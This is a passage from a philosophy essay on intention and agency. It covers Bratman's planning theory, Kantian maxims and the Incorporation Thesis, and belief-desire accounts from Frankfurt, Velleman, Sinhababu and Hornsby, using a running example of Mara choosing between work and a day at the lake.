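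Paul Grice held that whoever intends to do something believes that he will do it. This would give a simpler explanation of why intentions should be consistent with each other, since beliefs should be. Bratman thinks Grice's condition is too strong. He imagines intending to stop at a bookshop on the way home, while knowing that he tends to go into "automatic pilot" once he is on his bicycle. He plans to stop but does not believe that he will, because he may well forget. Strong consistency allows this, since it requires only that his beliefs not rule out his stopping.

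A compromise would be to require that a person who intends something believe she is more likely than not to do it. But suppose Mara thinks she has a 0.6 chance of visiting her sister this month and an independent 0.6 chance of repainting her kitchen. Each passes the test, yet her chance of doing both is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Under the compromise, she could rationally intend to do each but not to do both. Bratman rejects this result because people need to be able to combine their intentions into larger plans. *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* calls the demand that intentions fit together in this way agglomerativity.

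Gilbert Harman, whom Speaks discusses, noticed that it also seems irrational to hope for two things that cannot both happen, even though hoping for something does not involve believing that it will happen. If so, intentions are not the only attitudes that should not conflict with one another. Speaks replies that hope is subject at most to the weaker demand. A woman can reasonably hope for a recovery that she believes will not come, but she cannot reasonably intend to catch a train that she believes has left. This seems right, and it means that intention differs from other attitudes mainly because it is subject to strong consistency.

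### When to think again

A plan would be of little use if people reconsidered it every few minutes, but never reconsidering it would be dangerous. Davidson compared an intention for the future to an "interim report" of the agent's judgement, based on what she now knows and believes. He saw no general reason why she should act as she had intended if her view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this comparison makes it easy to overlook the value of stable intentions.

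He distinguishes changes of belief by how much reason they give to reconsider an intention. Someone who has decided to go to the theatre and then learns that it has burned down cannot rationally go on intending to see a play there. Learning instead that a friend will be in the audience gives them another reason to go and normally no reason to reconsider. The difficult cases lie between these two, when the news counts against the decision but doesn't make it impossible to carry out. For example, they may find on arriving that the tickets cost more than they expected, though they can afford them, or hear that a string quartet is playing nearby.

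Reopening the question also has drawbacks. While he is thinking about the quartet, he may miss the start of the play. He may also have arranged dinner near the theatre, so changing his mind would force him to revise other plans. He can therefore reasonably keep an intention that he would have dropped if he had reconsidered it.

Someone who has formed an intention will not usually calculate whether reconsidering it is worth the trouble, since the calculation would take up much of the time he is trying to save. Bratman says that people instead rely on habits of noticing some kinds of news and passing over others, mostly without deliberation. Such habits are reasonable if they can be expected to serve the person's rational desires well enough in the long run. Bratman concludes that it is reasonable to act on an intention if it was reasonable to form it and the person keeps it because of a reasonable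 habit.

These habits affect coordination with others as well as the effort spent on thinking. A man who cancels lunch whenever something slightly better turns up will find that people stop inviting him. Even if each cancellation were worth the trouble on its own, he would lose the benefits of being someone others can rely on.

### Mara settles on the lake

On Friday evening the forecast is good, and Mara decides to go to the lake. She tells her sister that she will be there by eleven, but she has not yet decided how to travel. A neighbour offers her a lift at noon, which she rules out because it conflicts with her plan. She could drive or take the 9.15 train. She still wants to meet her deadline, and this desire now helps her choose how to travel. She picks the train because she can translate a few pages on the way.

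On Saturday morning the forecast is slightly worse, and her chance of a good day at the lake falls from 0.9 to 0.8. If she were deciding from scratch by the belief-desire formula, she would stay at home to work. But she has already decided, and she habitually ignores small changes in the forecast, so she catches the train.

Now suppose the news is a storm warning, which lowers the chance to 0.1. The force in favour of the lake drops to 7 × 0.1 = 0.7. She can see without doing any arithmetic that her reason for going has almost disappeared, so she reopens the question, rings her sister and stays at home to work.

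| Saturday's news | Force for the lake | Force for working | Gain from switching to work, before costs | What Mara does after settling on the lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good forecast, as before | 6.3 | 6.0 | None | Goes |
| Slightly worse forecast | 5.6 | 6.0 | 0.4 | Goes without reconsidering |
| Storm warning | 0.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 | Reconsiders and works |

A belief-desire theorist can explain much of this by including the drawbacks of reconsidering in the sum. If rethinking the day and disappointing her sister would together count for more than 0.4 on the scale of Mara's desires, she does best to go to the lake when the forecast is slightly worse. Bratman's view differs when these drawbacks come to a little less, say 0.3. Reconsidering would then leave her better off by 0.1, but Mara doesn't notice this because her habit of ignoring small changes keeps her from looking into it. Bratman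 thinks she acts reasonably in going if the habit is a good one on the whole. The belief-desire theory, which weighs benefits and drawbacks on each occasion, implies that she has made a small mistake.

This makes Bratman's account resemble rule-utilitarianism, which judges acts by rules and judges the rules by their consequences. J. J. C. Smart accused rule-utilitarians of "superstitious rule-worship". He argued that if the only point of a rule is its good consequences, it makes no sense to follow it when breaking it would plainly have better ones. The same objection could be raised against anyone who keeps an intention out of habit. Bratman answers by limiting when the habits apply. Whatever her habits are, Mara must reconsider when it is obvious to her that she would do better to do so and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement, as in the case of the storm warning.

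The limit makes his view more plausible but also more modest. Mara's commitment protects her decision from doubts she has not examined, but does little to protect it if she clearly judges that she would be better off at her desk. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) came to think that the usefulness of planning does not fully explain why its norms have force in a particular case, and he looked for a further basis for them in self-governance.

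### Doing something intentionally without intending to do it

Bratman allows that people can act on purpose without a plan, and in 1984 he was unsure whether someone who catches an unexpected ball must intend anything. Unlike a blink, the catch is not a mere reflex. A standing intention to protect oneself from flying objects could explain the difference, but Bratman left this question open.

Bratman was more confident in rejecting what he called the *Simple View*, that to do something intentionally one must intend to do it. The view is attractive because a person who intentionally starts her car seems to intend to start it. Bratman's counterexample is an ambidextrous man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game he tries to guide a missile into a target, and he wins a reward for hitting either one. He knows that he cannot hit both, because the games are linked and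 shut down if he is about to hit both targets at once. But the targets are hard to hit, so he reasonably decides to play both games. If his chance with each hand were 0.2, and the two were independent, he would have a 0.32 chance of hitting exactly one target, compared with 0.2 if he played only one game.

Suppose that he hits the first target by skill, just as he was trying to. The argument then runs as follows:

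1. He hits the first target intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he must have intended to hit it.
3. His attitude to the second target was exactly the same, so he must have intended to hit that one too.
4. He knew that he could not hit both, so these two intentions would make him irrational.
5. He is not irrational, so the Simple View is false.

A defender of the Simple View might deny the first step and say that the man intentionally hit *one of the targets*, but did not intentionally hit the left-hand one in particular. Bratman replies that the man aims at each target separately, rather than firing a single shot at the pair. He adjusts his left hand by watching the left-hand target, and stops when he sees that he has hit it.

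Another response is to deny that the conflicting intentions would be irrational, since having both might be the best way to win. Bratman answers that the man needs only to *try* to hit each target. Speaks doubts that this will persuade Bratman's opponents, because anyone who thinks that hitting a target intentionally requires intending to hit it will probably say the same about trying to hit it. Speaks also compares the player with an author who believes every statement in her book but admits in the preface that some of them must be false. Her beliefs are inconsistent, yet she seems reasonable, so a person with inconsistent intentions may be reasonable too.

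Speaks finds another of Bratman's examples more convincing. A man runs a marathon in heirloom shoes and notices as he runs that he is wearing them down. Bratman thinks that he wears them down intentionally but doesn't intend to. He makes plans to reach the track by nine because he intends to run, but he makes no plans to damage his shoes. If they proved tougher than expected, he would not look for rougher ground. Whether someone plans for a result and adjusts what they do to bring it about is a good test of whether they intend it. The example's weakness is that people disagree about whether such a side effect is intentional, as they do about Anscombe's man who pumps poisoned water into a house. The video game example avoids that dispute, since the player wants to hit the target and is trying to. A defender of the Simple View therefore needs a separate answer to each example.

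Skilled movements are a further case, and they require a qualification to means-end coherence. A basketball player taking a jump shot knows he has to stop on his left foot. He need not intend to stop on that foot, because he plans at the level of whole shots and leaves the rest to his training. Yet if he has recently injured the foot and is conscious of landing on it, Bratman thinks he may well stop on it intentionally. A rational agent can thus fail to intend something he knows to be necessary, if it is a component of a skilled action and not a separate step towards it.

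Bratman's replacement for the Simple View distinguishes what a person intends from the *motivational potential* of her intention, meaning everything she could do intentionally in carrying it out. Hitting the first target belongs to the motivational potential of the player's intention, which may be just to try to hit it. Bratman admits that this term marks a gap that a full theory would have to fill. For cases like the video game, he sketches four conditions: the agent wants to do the thing and for that reason intends to try; she does it in the course of carrying out this intention; she does it in the way she was trying to; and her success depends "in an appropriate way" on her skills. The last condition brings back Davidson's problem of deviant causes, because Bratman does not say which ways of depending on skill are appropriate.

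## Acting on a maxim and the agent's own part in action

On Bratman's account, a person's intentions control what she does, but she might have played no part in forming them. A desire could cause an intention, and the intention could cause a movement, while she is no more involved than she is in digestion. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent and usually introduce it with two examples, an unwilling drug addict and a quarrel between old friends.

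### The addict and the quarrel

In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two drug addicts. Each wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and in each the craving is stronger. One of them hates his addiction and wants to be moved by his desire to refrain. Frankfurt called this a *second-order volition*, a desire about which of his desires should govern his conduct. The other addict has no such preference. Frankfurt called him a *wanton*, someone who "does not care about his will" (quoted in *Frankfurt's Theory*). Animals and small children are wantons too.

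The belief-desire model explains both addicts in the same way, because the stronger desire moves each of them to act. Frankfurt thought this missed an important difference. The unwilling addict takes one side in the struggle between his desires and loses, so he can say that a force other than his own moves him to take the drug. The wanton takes neither side, so he can't win or lose. Frankfurt concluded that a person has second-order volitions, and that her will is free if she is free to have the will she wants. He was not trying to show that the unwilling addict fails to act.

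David Velleman gave an example in 1992 that involves no compulsion, so a defender of the model cannot dismiss it as a special case on that ground, as they might dismiss addiction. A man meets an old friend to settle a minor difference. The friend's offhand remarks provoke him, he answers more and more sharply, and they part in anger. He realises afterwards that his grievances had built up over several weeks into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his words so hurtful. His desires caused a decision, which caused his behaviour, yet he may feel that his resentment was speaking and not him.

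Velleman used the example to argue that desires, beliefs and intentions can all work normally without the agent taking part. The resentful man's desires and decision operate as they would in any ordinary action, so, as *The Agent's Role in the Causation of Action* points out, this is not a deviant causal chain. The climber's case is different, because his wish to be rid of his companion loosens his grip by making him nervous, which is not how desires normally produce actions. Velleman concluded that the belief-desire account describes what happens when someone acts halfheartedly or unwittingly, but not human action at its best. In the best cases, he thought, the agent forms an intention in the light of her reasons and then acts in the light of that intention. He accepted that this must consist of events in her mind, but thought the usual account left out the events that matter.

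The example is less clear than it seems, because the man doesn't know at the time that he has decided anything. He could not have planned around his resolution, for instance by cancelling a holiday the friends had booked, so Bratman would have some reason to doubt that the man intended to end the friendship. Perhaps the example shows only that full-blooded action requires awareness of what one is doing, which would be a fairly small addition to the belief-desire model.

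### Is the agent already in the story?

Mele's reply to Velleman, that someone who acts on a motive she disowns is still taking part in the action, would also apply to the quarrel. In 2012 Michael Smith went further, arguing that the belief-desire account, properly stated, already gives the agent a role. On his view, every action involves a desire, a belief about means, and the agent's exercise of a capacity to be instrumentally rational, which means putting the desire and belief together and acting accordingly.

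Smith tests whether someone has exercised this capacity by asking whether her action would have varied with the contents of her desires and beliefs. He imagines a pianist who wants to seem nervous and therefore plays a G sharp where the score has a G. The pianist plays the wrong note intentionally only if he would have played the G had he not wanted to seem nervous, and an F had he thought that an F would make him seem nervous. The climber fails this test because his nerves would have loosened his grip even if he had believed that he could get rid of the other man only by cutting the rope.

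Smith thought that this capacity plays the intermediate role that Velleman assigned to the agent. *The Agent's Role in the Causation of Action* objects that a person can be instrumentally rational and still not fully take part in what she does. The quarrel seems to be such a case. If the man had wanted to hurt his friend less, he would probably have spoken more mildly, and if he had thought that silence would hurt more, he might have said nothing. His behaviour passes Smith's test, although he never considered whether he had good reason to end the friendship. So Smith can distinguish an action from a slip of the hand well, but Velleman wanted to distinguish actions in which the agent takes sides among her motives from actions in which she does not.

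### What a maxim contains

The Kantian answer is that an agent takes part in her action by acting on a maxim. Kant distinguished a maxim, which is a person's own principle, from a law, which is valid for everyone. In one of his examples, a man's maxim is roughly that when he believes he is short of money, he will borrow some and promise to repay it, though he knows he never will. This maxim includes a circumstance (the shortage of money), an act (the false promise) and an end (getting the money).

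People can do the same thing while acting on different maxims, or principles. Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. A second shopkeeper might charge the same price because he thinks he owes his customers honesty, and customers would notice no difference between the two.

Viljanen (2020), in *Kant on Moral Agency*, quotes Rob Gressis's list of points on which most scholars agree. According to the list, everyone always acts on maxims, and maxims determine what people do in particular situations through more specific rules. Each person also has a highest maxim, which affects the others she adopts. A maxim is therefore usually more general than one of Bratman's plans. Mara's plan might be to catch the 9.15 train, while her maxim would concern when and why she takes days out.

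Kant thought that people cannot act without desire. He defined the faculty of desire as the power to bring things about by representing them, and every living thing that acts has this power. Viljanen explains that in an animal, a feeling of pleasure or pain directs this faculty. The animal then strives for something and, if nothing prevents it, meets a need. Human beings have inclinations too, so Kant had to explain whether these move us in the same way.

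In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793, 6:24), Kant answered that an incentive can determine a free power of choice to act only if the person has taken it up into her maxim, making it her general rule to act on it. This applies to respect for the moral law as well as to inclinations. Kant was arguing that nobody is morally neutral. If respect for the law doesn't govern what someone does, a contrary incentive must, and she is responsible for that incentive because she had to adopt it into her maxim.

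Henry Allison named this the Incorporation Thesis in 1990. In the passages that Viljanen quotes, Allison claims that a desire becomes a reason to act only under a rule that tells the agent to satisfy it, and that she adopts this rule spontaneously, without the desire causing her to. Humeans could accept that not every desire gives a person a reason, since they have their own accounts of which desires it is rational to satisfy. But they can't accept that people adopt rules for action without any desire causing them to.

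### Combat and constitution

In a 1999 essay on Plato and Kant, Christine Korsgaard contrasted two models of inner conflict. On the *combat model*, reason and the passions are forces inside a person, and the stronger one determines what she does. Korsgaard objected that this does not explain how the person herself acts. If she is the place where the battle happens, then she doesn't act, no matter which side wins. If she is one of the two sides, we need to know why she is that one, and it seems arbitrary to say she must be reason.

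Korsgaard took her *constitutional model* from Plato's comparison of the soul with a city, in which appetite makes proposals, reason decides whether to act on them, and spirit carries out the decision. A city spends money when its officials follow the proper procedure. If a crowd, however large, breaks into the treasury and spends the money, the city has not spent it. Likewise, a person acts when she decides in accordance with her principles, however strong the desires on either side.

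Kant's account of moral conflict in the *Religion* shows how such a decision can work without weighing. He thought that good and bad people both take self-love and the moral law into their maxims, but differ in which incentive they make the condition of the other. A good person pursues her own happiness on condition that she does nothing wrong, while a bad person does what is right on condition that it doesn't interfere with her happiness.

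Mara could order her two aims this way by adopting the maxim of taking outings only when her promised work is safe. Suppose she counts it as safe if she has at least a 0.9 chance of meeting the deadline without working that day. The chance is now 0.3, so she stays at home without needing to ask how much she wants to go to the lake. If her client extends the deadline, her chance might rise to 0.95 without Saturday's work and 0.98 with it, and her maxim would then allow her to go.

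| Situation | Force for the lake | Force for working | Acting on the greater force | Acting on the maxim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good forecast | 6.3 | 6.0 | Goes | Works |
| Good forecast, desire for the lake twice as strong | 12.6 | 6.0 | Goes | Works |
| Slightly worse forecast | 5.6 | 6.0 | Works | Works |
| Good forecast, deadline extended | 6.3 | 0.3 | Goes | May go |

A belief-desire theorist could try to get the same results by making Mara's desire to meet her deadline stronger. If it had strength 25, its force before the extension would be 25 × 0.6 = 15, and she would stay at home in all of the first three situations. But she would still go under the good forecast if her desire for the lake were stronger than about 16.7, since 16.7 × 0.9 is roughly 15. If she acted on the maxim, she would stay at home however strong that desire was.

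The desire theorist can do better by building the condition into the desire. Perhaps a day at the lake appeals to Mara only when her work is safe. This desire would produce the same choices as the maxim, so we can't tell which account is right by watching what she does. The Kantian's distinctive claim is that Mara imposes the condition on her desire for the lake, rather than simply finding that she desires the lake only on that condition.

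### Finding the agent among her motives

Other philosophers have tried to say what the agent contributes without Kant's idea of spontaneity. Frankfurt thought that the unwilling addict, by forming his second-order volition, *identifies* with his desire to refrain and makes it more truly his own. In 1975 Gary Watson objected that a second-order volition is just another desire. If the addict can be a bystander to his craving, he could also be one to his desire not to act on it, and a third-order desire would raise the same question. Frankfurt held that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to one of his desires. But then we need to know what makes this commitment his own, which is what identification was supposed to explain.

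Watson suggested that an agent's values represent her own standpoint. Velleman replied that people can be alienated from their values too, as when someone is still moved by the values of a strict upbringing that she has come to reject. He looked instead for a motive that an agent could not disown, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. This desire drives a person to ask whether she should act on her other motives, so she can't question the desire itself without acting on it.

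Velleman (2014), in *Responses to Critics*, uses crying to illustrate the difference this kind of motive makes. Someone who sobs uncontrollably is not acting, but he is if he gets hold of himself and then settles down to have a good cry. His crying now also expresses his awareness of his grief and his sense that crying is the thing to do.

Velleman thought that the desire to act in accordance with reasons settles conflicts by adding its force to other motives. Suppose that under the good forecast Mara thinks she has better reason to work, and her desire to act in accordance with reasons adds 0.5 to that side. Working then totals 6.5 against 6.3 for the lake, so she stays at home. This is still the combat model, but one of the competing desires always adds force to the action the agent thinks she has better reason to take.

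A further difficulty is that an agent can certainly lose interest in acting for the *best* reason, even if she can't stop wanting to act for *some* reason. Mara has some reason to work and some reason to go to the lake, so only a desire to act for the best reason would help her choose work, and she can disown that desire.

In his later work, Bratman answered the problem by appealing to policies about desires. A woman might have a policy of not counting her desire for revenge as a reason when she decides how to treat a colleague. Bratman argued that such a policy represents her own standpoint because it connects what she thinks and does at different times, and he thought such connections are part of what makes someone the same person over the years. He added that the policy must not conflict with her other policies about which desires to count. This account plausibly explains the quarrel,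 because no such policy supported the resentment that moved the man.

Mara's maxim could easily be one of these policies, that of not counting her wish for an outing when promised work is at risk. But Bratman explains a policy's authority by its role in the person's psychology, so he doesn't need to say, as the Kantians do, that she adopted it spontaneously.

### Choosing the reason one acts on

In *Rationality in Action* (2001), John Searle wrote that people don't usually experience their reasons as sufficient to make them decide as they do. He called this *the gap*, and also found it between making a decision and starting to act on it, and between starting a long task, such as learning a language, and continuing it. He argued that we can make sense of decisions only by assuming a self that acts in the gap. The experience of the gap is weak evidence that reasons don't cause decisions, because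 a cause can be sufficient without seeming so to the person it affects. Searle left open whether anything in the brain corresponds to the gap.

His argument about choosing reasons is harder to answer. Someone may have several reasons to vote for a candidate, yet vote for her because of only one of them. If reasons were simply forces, it seems that all of them would contribute to the vote. Korsgaard similarly holds that an agent chooses a whole action, including the aim for which she does it.

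Sinhababu argues that a desire about one's desires, or second-order volition, can explain this. Suppose the voter wants the candidate's housing policy to be her reason and would be ashamed to vote because of looks. When she notices that the candidate's looks are about to sway her, her second-order volition pushes against voting for that reason. If it is strong enough to block that motive, only her support for the housing policy moves her to vote.

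This can fail in several ways. The second-order volition might be too weak. The voter might not know what is moving her, as happens with people who sincerely want not to act from racist attitudes but do so without noticing. Or the motive she prefers might be too weak to produce the action alone. Sinhababu illustrates the last of these with a poor woman who is proposed to by a kind, rich and elderly king. She would love to marry him for his kindness, but knows that she would have turned him down if he had been a commoner, so she can't marry him for his kindness alone.

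Mara might have the same problem. Under the slightly worse forecast, the force in favour of working is 6.0. Suppose 4.0 of this comes from her wish to be paid and 2.0 from her wish to keep her promise. She would like to work purely because she promised. If she blocks her wish to be paid, the force in favour of working falls to 2.0, against 5.6 for the lake, so she goes to the lake and breaks her promise.

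Kant would have rejected this conclusion. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he imagined a prince who threatens to execute a man unless the man gives false evidence against someone honest. Kant thought the man might not dare to say he would refuse, but would admit that he could, because he knows he ought to. On Sinhababu's account, the man could refuse only if his other desires could together outweigh his love of life.

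The example of the king gives Sinhababu only limited support. The woman can't make herself love kindness more by deciding to, but Kant claimed that we can do what we ought to do whatever our inclinations are, not that we can choose our inclinations. The example doesn't test his claim. Sinhababu has a stronger argument in his observation that people seldom choose their reasons. They cook and cross the street without caring which of their motives is moving them. Sinhababu's account predicts this, since people usually have no strong desire about the matter. It is harder to reconcile with Korsgaard's view that every action involves choosing its aim.

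### Hornsby's objection to adding more states

Jennifer Hornsby thinks that adding desires, policies or any other states of mind to the belief-desire account cannot restore the agent's own part in action. In *Agency and Actions*, Hornsby (2004) criticises what she calls the standard story, according to which beliefs and desires cause the bodily movements that are our actions. One of her objections is that people often do things intentionally without moving, so there is no movement for a desire to cause. For example, a woman who decides not to take a chocolate keeps her hand where it is, and someone who doesn't want to be disturbed lets the telephone ring.

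Hornsby also imagines a woman who spoils a show because she wants revenge on its producer. She might put a sleeping tablet in the star's drink, or simply not turn up. Her wish for revenge explains what she did equally well in both cases, but she makes a bodily movement that spoils the show only in the first. Hornsby concludes that we explain actions by learning something about the person, not by finding an event inside her that caused another event.

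In *Agency and Alienation*, Hornsby objects to Velleman's use of a mental state to stand in for the agent. The nerve impulses and muscles involved in raising an arm can fully explain how the arm comes to rise, yet nobody in that explanation raises it. Hornsby thinks that a description in terms of mental states and events has the same defect, and that adding one more state doesn't fix it. She says that such a state "brings too little too late". It is too little because the agent is a human being, not a state of mind, and too late because human beings are already involved in the causes of their actions, as the ones who have the desires and beliefs.

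Hornsby also finds it odd that Velleman thought the standard story adequate for people who are depressed or resentful but not for everyone else. We understand depressed people as agents who fail to exercise some of their capacities, so they are agents as much as anyone is. Ordinary action doesn't need a special ingredient either. A woman who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys an evening paper before catching her bus isn't examining her motives or expressing her deepest values, but her action isn't defective. Mele defends the standard story, but according to *Agency and Alienation* he agrees that no single state of mind distinguishes action at its best.

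Hornsby's examples of not moving are a good objection to the claim that every action is a movement caused by a desire. They are a weaker objection to the general claim that people act as they do because of what they want and believe, since she explains her own examples by what people want and believe. She holds that someone raises her arm intentionally if she tries to raise it and thereby exercises her capacity to raise it, so that it rises because she tries. Hornsby admits that this account is circular, so it won't satisfy anyone who, like Davidson, hoped to learn what distinguishes exercising this capacity from a nervous climber's hand slipping.

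### Habit and childhood

The woman who buys her evening paper is also a problem for the Kantians. If our ordinary explanation of what she does is complete, we don't need to add a maxim to it. A Kantian can reply that people don't have to think about their maxims while acting on them. If asked why she buys the paper, the woman could say that she likes something to read on the bus, and this would reveal her maxim. But if every habit a person can explain counts as a maxim, the claim that people always act on maxims risks becoming empty, as the claim that they act on their strongest desire did. The Kantian needs some independent sign of a maxim, such as that the woman would stop buying the paper if she began driving to work.

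Viljanen argues that Kant himself did not think people always act on maxims. He starts from Kant's general theory of action, on which to act is just to bring something about through the faculty of desire. Kant distinguished a higher part of this faculty, the will, from a lower part directed mainly by agreeable objects. He also wrote in a handwritten note that when an opposing influence hinders a power, the power can keep striving without producing its effect. Viljanen concludes that the Incorporation Thesis captures only part of Kant's view of human action and neglects our sensuous side. If he is right, habits don't threaten Kant's view, but the view becomes more modest. Like Bratman's, it allows that people sometimes act without the kind of commitment that makes an action most fully their own.

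Young children raise a related difficulty. A two-year-old who grabs a biscuit is probably not acting on a maxim, while a ten-year-old who leaves the last one for her brother may well be. But there was probably no particular day on which she first incorporated an incentive into a maxim. Hornsby suggests thinking of agency as a matter of degree, depending on factors such as how much self-control people have and how well they respond to reasons. This fits the way children grow up better than a sharp division between agents who incorporate their incentives and creatures that don't. A Kantian could accept that the ability develops gradually, but would then have to explain what it means to incorporate an incentive partially.

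### The regress of maxims

If every free action requires a maxim, and adopting a maxim is itself a free action, then a person needs a further maxim to adopt one. That maxim would need another, and so on without end. Kant discussed this problem in a footnote to the *Religion* and concluded that we can't discover the first ground on which we adopt our maxims. He also held that each person freely chooses her highest maxim, but not at any moment in time. This stops the regress, but it is hard to understand how someone could choose anything outside time.

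A simpler reply is that adopting a maxim is part of acting on it, not a separate action. When Mara stays at home and works because she promised, treating the promise as her reason is part of how she works. This stops the regress of actions, but we can still ask why she acts on this maxim and not another. Any reason she has presumably depends on a more basic maxim, and if she has no reason, her most basic maxim seems arbitrary.

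Korsgaard tries to avoid this result by arguing that some principles are not optional, because nobody could be an agent without them. She thinks a person who followed no principle at all would be a mere series of impulses. But this argument supports only very general principles and doesn't explain why Mara puts promised work before outings. The belief-desire theorist can say that explanations end with desires that a person simply has. That is a clear stopping place, though the Kantian will object that the agent had no part in it.

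### Bad and weak-willed action

In 1785 Kant wrote that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same. Henry Sidgwick objected a century later that if people are free only when they act morally, wrongdoers are not free and so not responsible for what they do. The Incorporation Thesis answers this objection well. A thief is responsible for acting on his greed because he has freely made it his principle to respect other people's property only when it suits him.

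Korsgaard's constitutional model makes bad action harder to explain. If a person acts only when she follows her constitution, someone whose soul is badly governed may seem hardly to act at all. Korsgaard accepts that bad actions are defective as actions, much as a badly built house is defective as a house. But a cold and methodical thief may be better organised than most honest people, so she also has to argue that his soul only appears to be well ordered.

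Weak-willed action is harder to explain on this account. Suppose Mara still accepts her maxim about outings, but her sister's photograph of the lake makes her long to go, and she goes, already ashamed of herself on the train. If her longing overpowered her, an incentive has moved her without her taking it up into a maxim. If she did take it up, she has adopted an exception for today, and is following her latest maxim rather than failing to follow her earlier one.

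Allison chooses the second explanation. He thinks a person who says she was too weak to resist is deceiving herself about a choice she made. This fits an item on Gressis's list, that maxims describe what people intend and do not prescribe conduct they may fail to live up to. But then nobody can act against a maxim she still holds, as Mara seems to do. Kant's description of moral frailty in the *Religion* is closer to how she would describe herself. He says a frail person has taken the good into her maxim, but when the time comes to act, it is a weaker incentive than inclination. This sounds like the combat model and gives some support to Viljanen's view that incorporation is only part of Kant's account.

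### Can the adoption of a maxim have causes?

Scholars also disagree about whether psychological causes can lead a person to adopt a maxim. Allison denies that they can. In *Kant's Theory of Action* (2009), Richard McCarty reads Kant as a psychological determinist, though Viljanen notes that even McCarty thinks people act only on maxims. The determinist reading has some support in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, where Kant wrote that if we knew all of a person's incentives and circumstances, we could predict her conduct as surely as an eclipse. He thought she could still be free, because what we observe of her in time is only the appearance of a character for which she is responsible.

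If McCarty is right, a belief-desire theorist could accept most of Kant's psychology. Desires would lead people to adopt maxims, and maxims would lead them to act. The two sides would still disagree about whether people have a freedom outside time, but no psychological evidence could settle this.

Allison holds that we have to *conceive* of adopting a maxim as spontaneous, because a rational agent must regard herself as determining what she does. This is plausible as a claim about deliberation, since Mara can't decide how to spend Saturday by waiting to see which of her desires proves strongest. But her desires could still cause her decision. Someone adding up a bill also has to work out the total rather than predict what her brain will make her write, and no one infers from this that her answer has no cause.

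## Whether an intention is only a kind of desire

If an intention is only a desire and a belief that stand in the right relation, Bratman could still be right that people make plans, fill in the details and are slow to reconsider their plans. But his planning view would then describe how the belief-desire model works in creatures who think ahead, rather than replace it.

In *Disjunctivism about Intending*, Levy (2021) rejects an assumption both sides share, that intending is a state of mind. On Levy's view, someone who acts with the intention of opening a window is either opening it intentionally or trying and failing to open it, and no single state is common to the two cases. Levy acknowledges that nearly all philosophers of action disagree.

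### How Davidson changed his mind

In 1978, Davidson gave up his view that to state an intention is only to redescribe an action. He did so because of pure intending, in which someone intends to do something but has not begun it. He concluded that a reviewer who has not yet opened the book is already in a state of intending, and he saw no reason to deny that she is in the same state once she is at work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains that the point applies widely because almost every action takes time. A reviewer writing her second paragraph intends to write the last one but has not started it, just as she intended to write the whole review before she began.

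Davidson identified this state with an all-out, or unconditional, judgement in favour of the act, a kind of judgement he had already used to explain weakness of will. The reviewer intends to write the review when she judges, without qualification, that writing it is desirable. She must also have no belief that rules out her writing it, because Davidson thought nobody can intend what they believe to be impossible.

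Davidson thus stopped trying to explain intentions by the desires and beliefs that lead to them. But he still put intentions in the same family as desires, as Tolvanen points out in *Intentions in tension* (2019). For him, both are favourable attitudes, but only intentions are unconditional. Few philosophers have followed him in treating an intention as a judgement of value. A smoker can conclude, without qualification, that it would be better to quit and still not intend to quit, which suggests that judging and intending are different.

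### Wanting most and expecting to act

Other philosophers continued the project that Davidson had abandoned. In 1973 Robert Audi proposed that a person intends to do something if and only if she believes that she will (or probably will) do it, wants to do it, and has no incompatible want that is at least as strong. Incompatible wants that she has temporarily forgotten do not count.

Wayne Davis objected that Audi's conditions leave out any link between the want and the belief. In his example, someone pushes John out of a helicopter over a trout pond. John expects to scare the fish when he hits the water, and he wants to scare them because his arch-enemy is fishing there. He meets Audi's conditions, but he hardly intends to scare the fish. Davis's 1984 definition requires that a person believe he will do the thing *because* he wants to, and that he believe his desire will move him to act accordingly.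 John fails this test, since he would hit the water whatever he wanted.

Alfred Mele's example of Alan is a problem for both definitions. Alan wants to humiliate Carl at a party this evening more than he wants anything incompatible with that. He thinks it would be wrong and decides to resist, but he has resisted such desires only a quarter of the time in the past, so he expects to give in. He meets Audi's conditions for intending to humiliate Carl, even though he has decided not to. He seems to meet Davis's too, because his expectation rests on what he knows about his own desire.

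Michael Ridge defended the belief-desire model by saying that if Alan does humiliate Carl, nobody will believe that he had no intention of doing so. That may be true of the moment when Alan speaks. But as Tolvanen replies, Mele's claim is about what Alan intends well before the party, when it seems right to say that he does not intend to humiliate anyone. Audi and Davis allow a person to view his own future as a good forecaster would, but what Alan predicts he will do differs from what he has decided to do.

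### Three conditions for an intention

Sinhababu drops the requirement that people expect to do what they intend, and looks instead at what they are ready to do. On his account, a person intends an outcome if there is some behaviour and some situation such that:

1. She desires the outcome.
2. She believes that the situation will arise, and that behaving in this way when it does would make the outcome more likely.
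3. If she came to believe that the situation had arisen, the desire and the belief would produce enough motivational force to make her start behaving in this way, without further practical reasoning.

The intention is the desire itself, and the other conditions specify when a desire counts as an intention. Sinhababu equally accepts saying that the intention is the desire and the belief together. On Friday evening, Mara desires a day at the lake, believes that the 9.15 train will run on Saturday, and believes that boarding it would make the day at the lake more likely. If she believed that the train was about to leave, she would board it without further thought. She therefore intends to spend the day at the lake.

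The account correctly allows people to intend what they think unlikely. A basketball player who shoots from beyond halfway as time runs out intends the ball to go in, though he knows such shots hardly ever do. The account is also meant to describe only human beings. Sinhababu accepts that people could use Bratman's ideas to build artificial intelligences whose intentions do not consist of desires and beliefs.

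The condition about readiness to act excludes some intentions. Sinhababu gives the example of a student who fervently intends to do something, someday, about global poverty. Tolvanen observes that if this student came to believe that the day had arrived, he would probably start thinking about what to do rather than acting. He would therefore fail the condition. Such cases are common, because most plans begin with gaps. One could loosen the condition to include people who would start working out how to act. But someone who has not made up his mind would also start thinking when the moment came, so the looser condition would count him as having an intention.

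Alan's case may be a problem here too. If he would start mocking Carl without further thought as soon as he believed the party had begun, he meets all three conditions in the morning, despite his decision.

### What desire can explain

Bratman argues that intention is a separate state from desire because intentions control conduct, have inertia and provide starting points for further reasoning. Sinhababu tries to explain all three facts by what desires do. For each fact, it matters whether he explains only how people usually behave or also the norms that apply to them.

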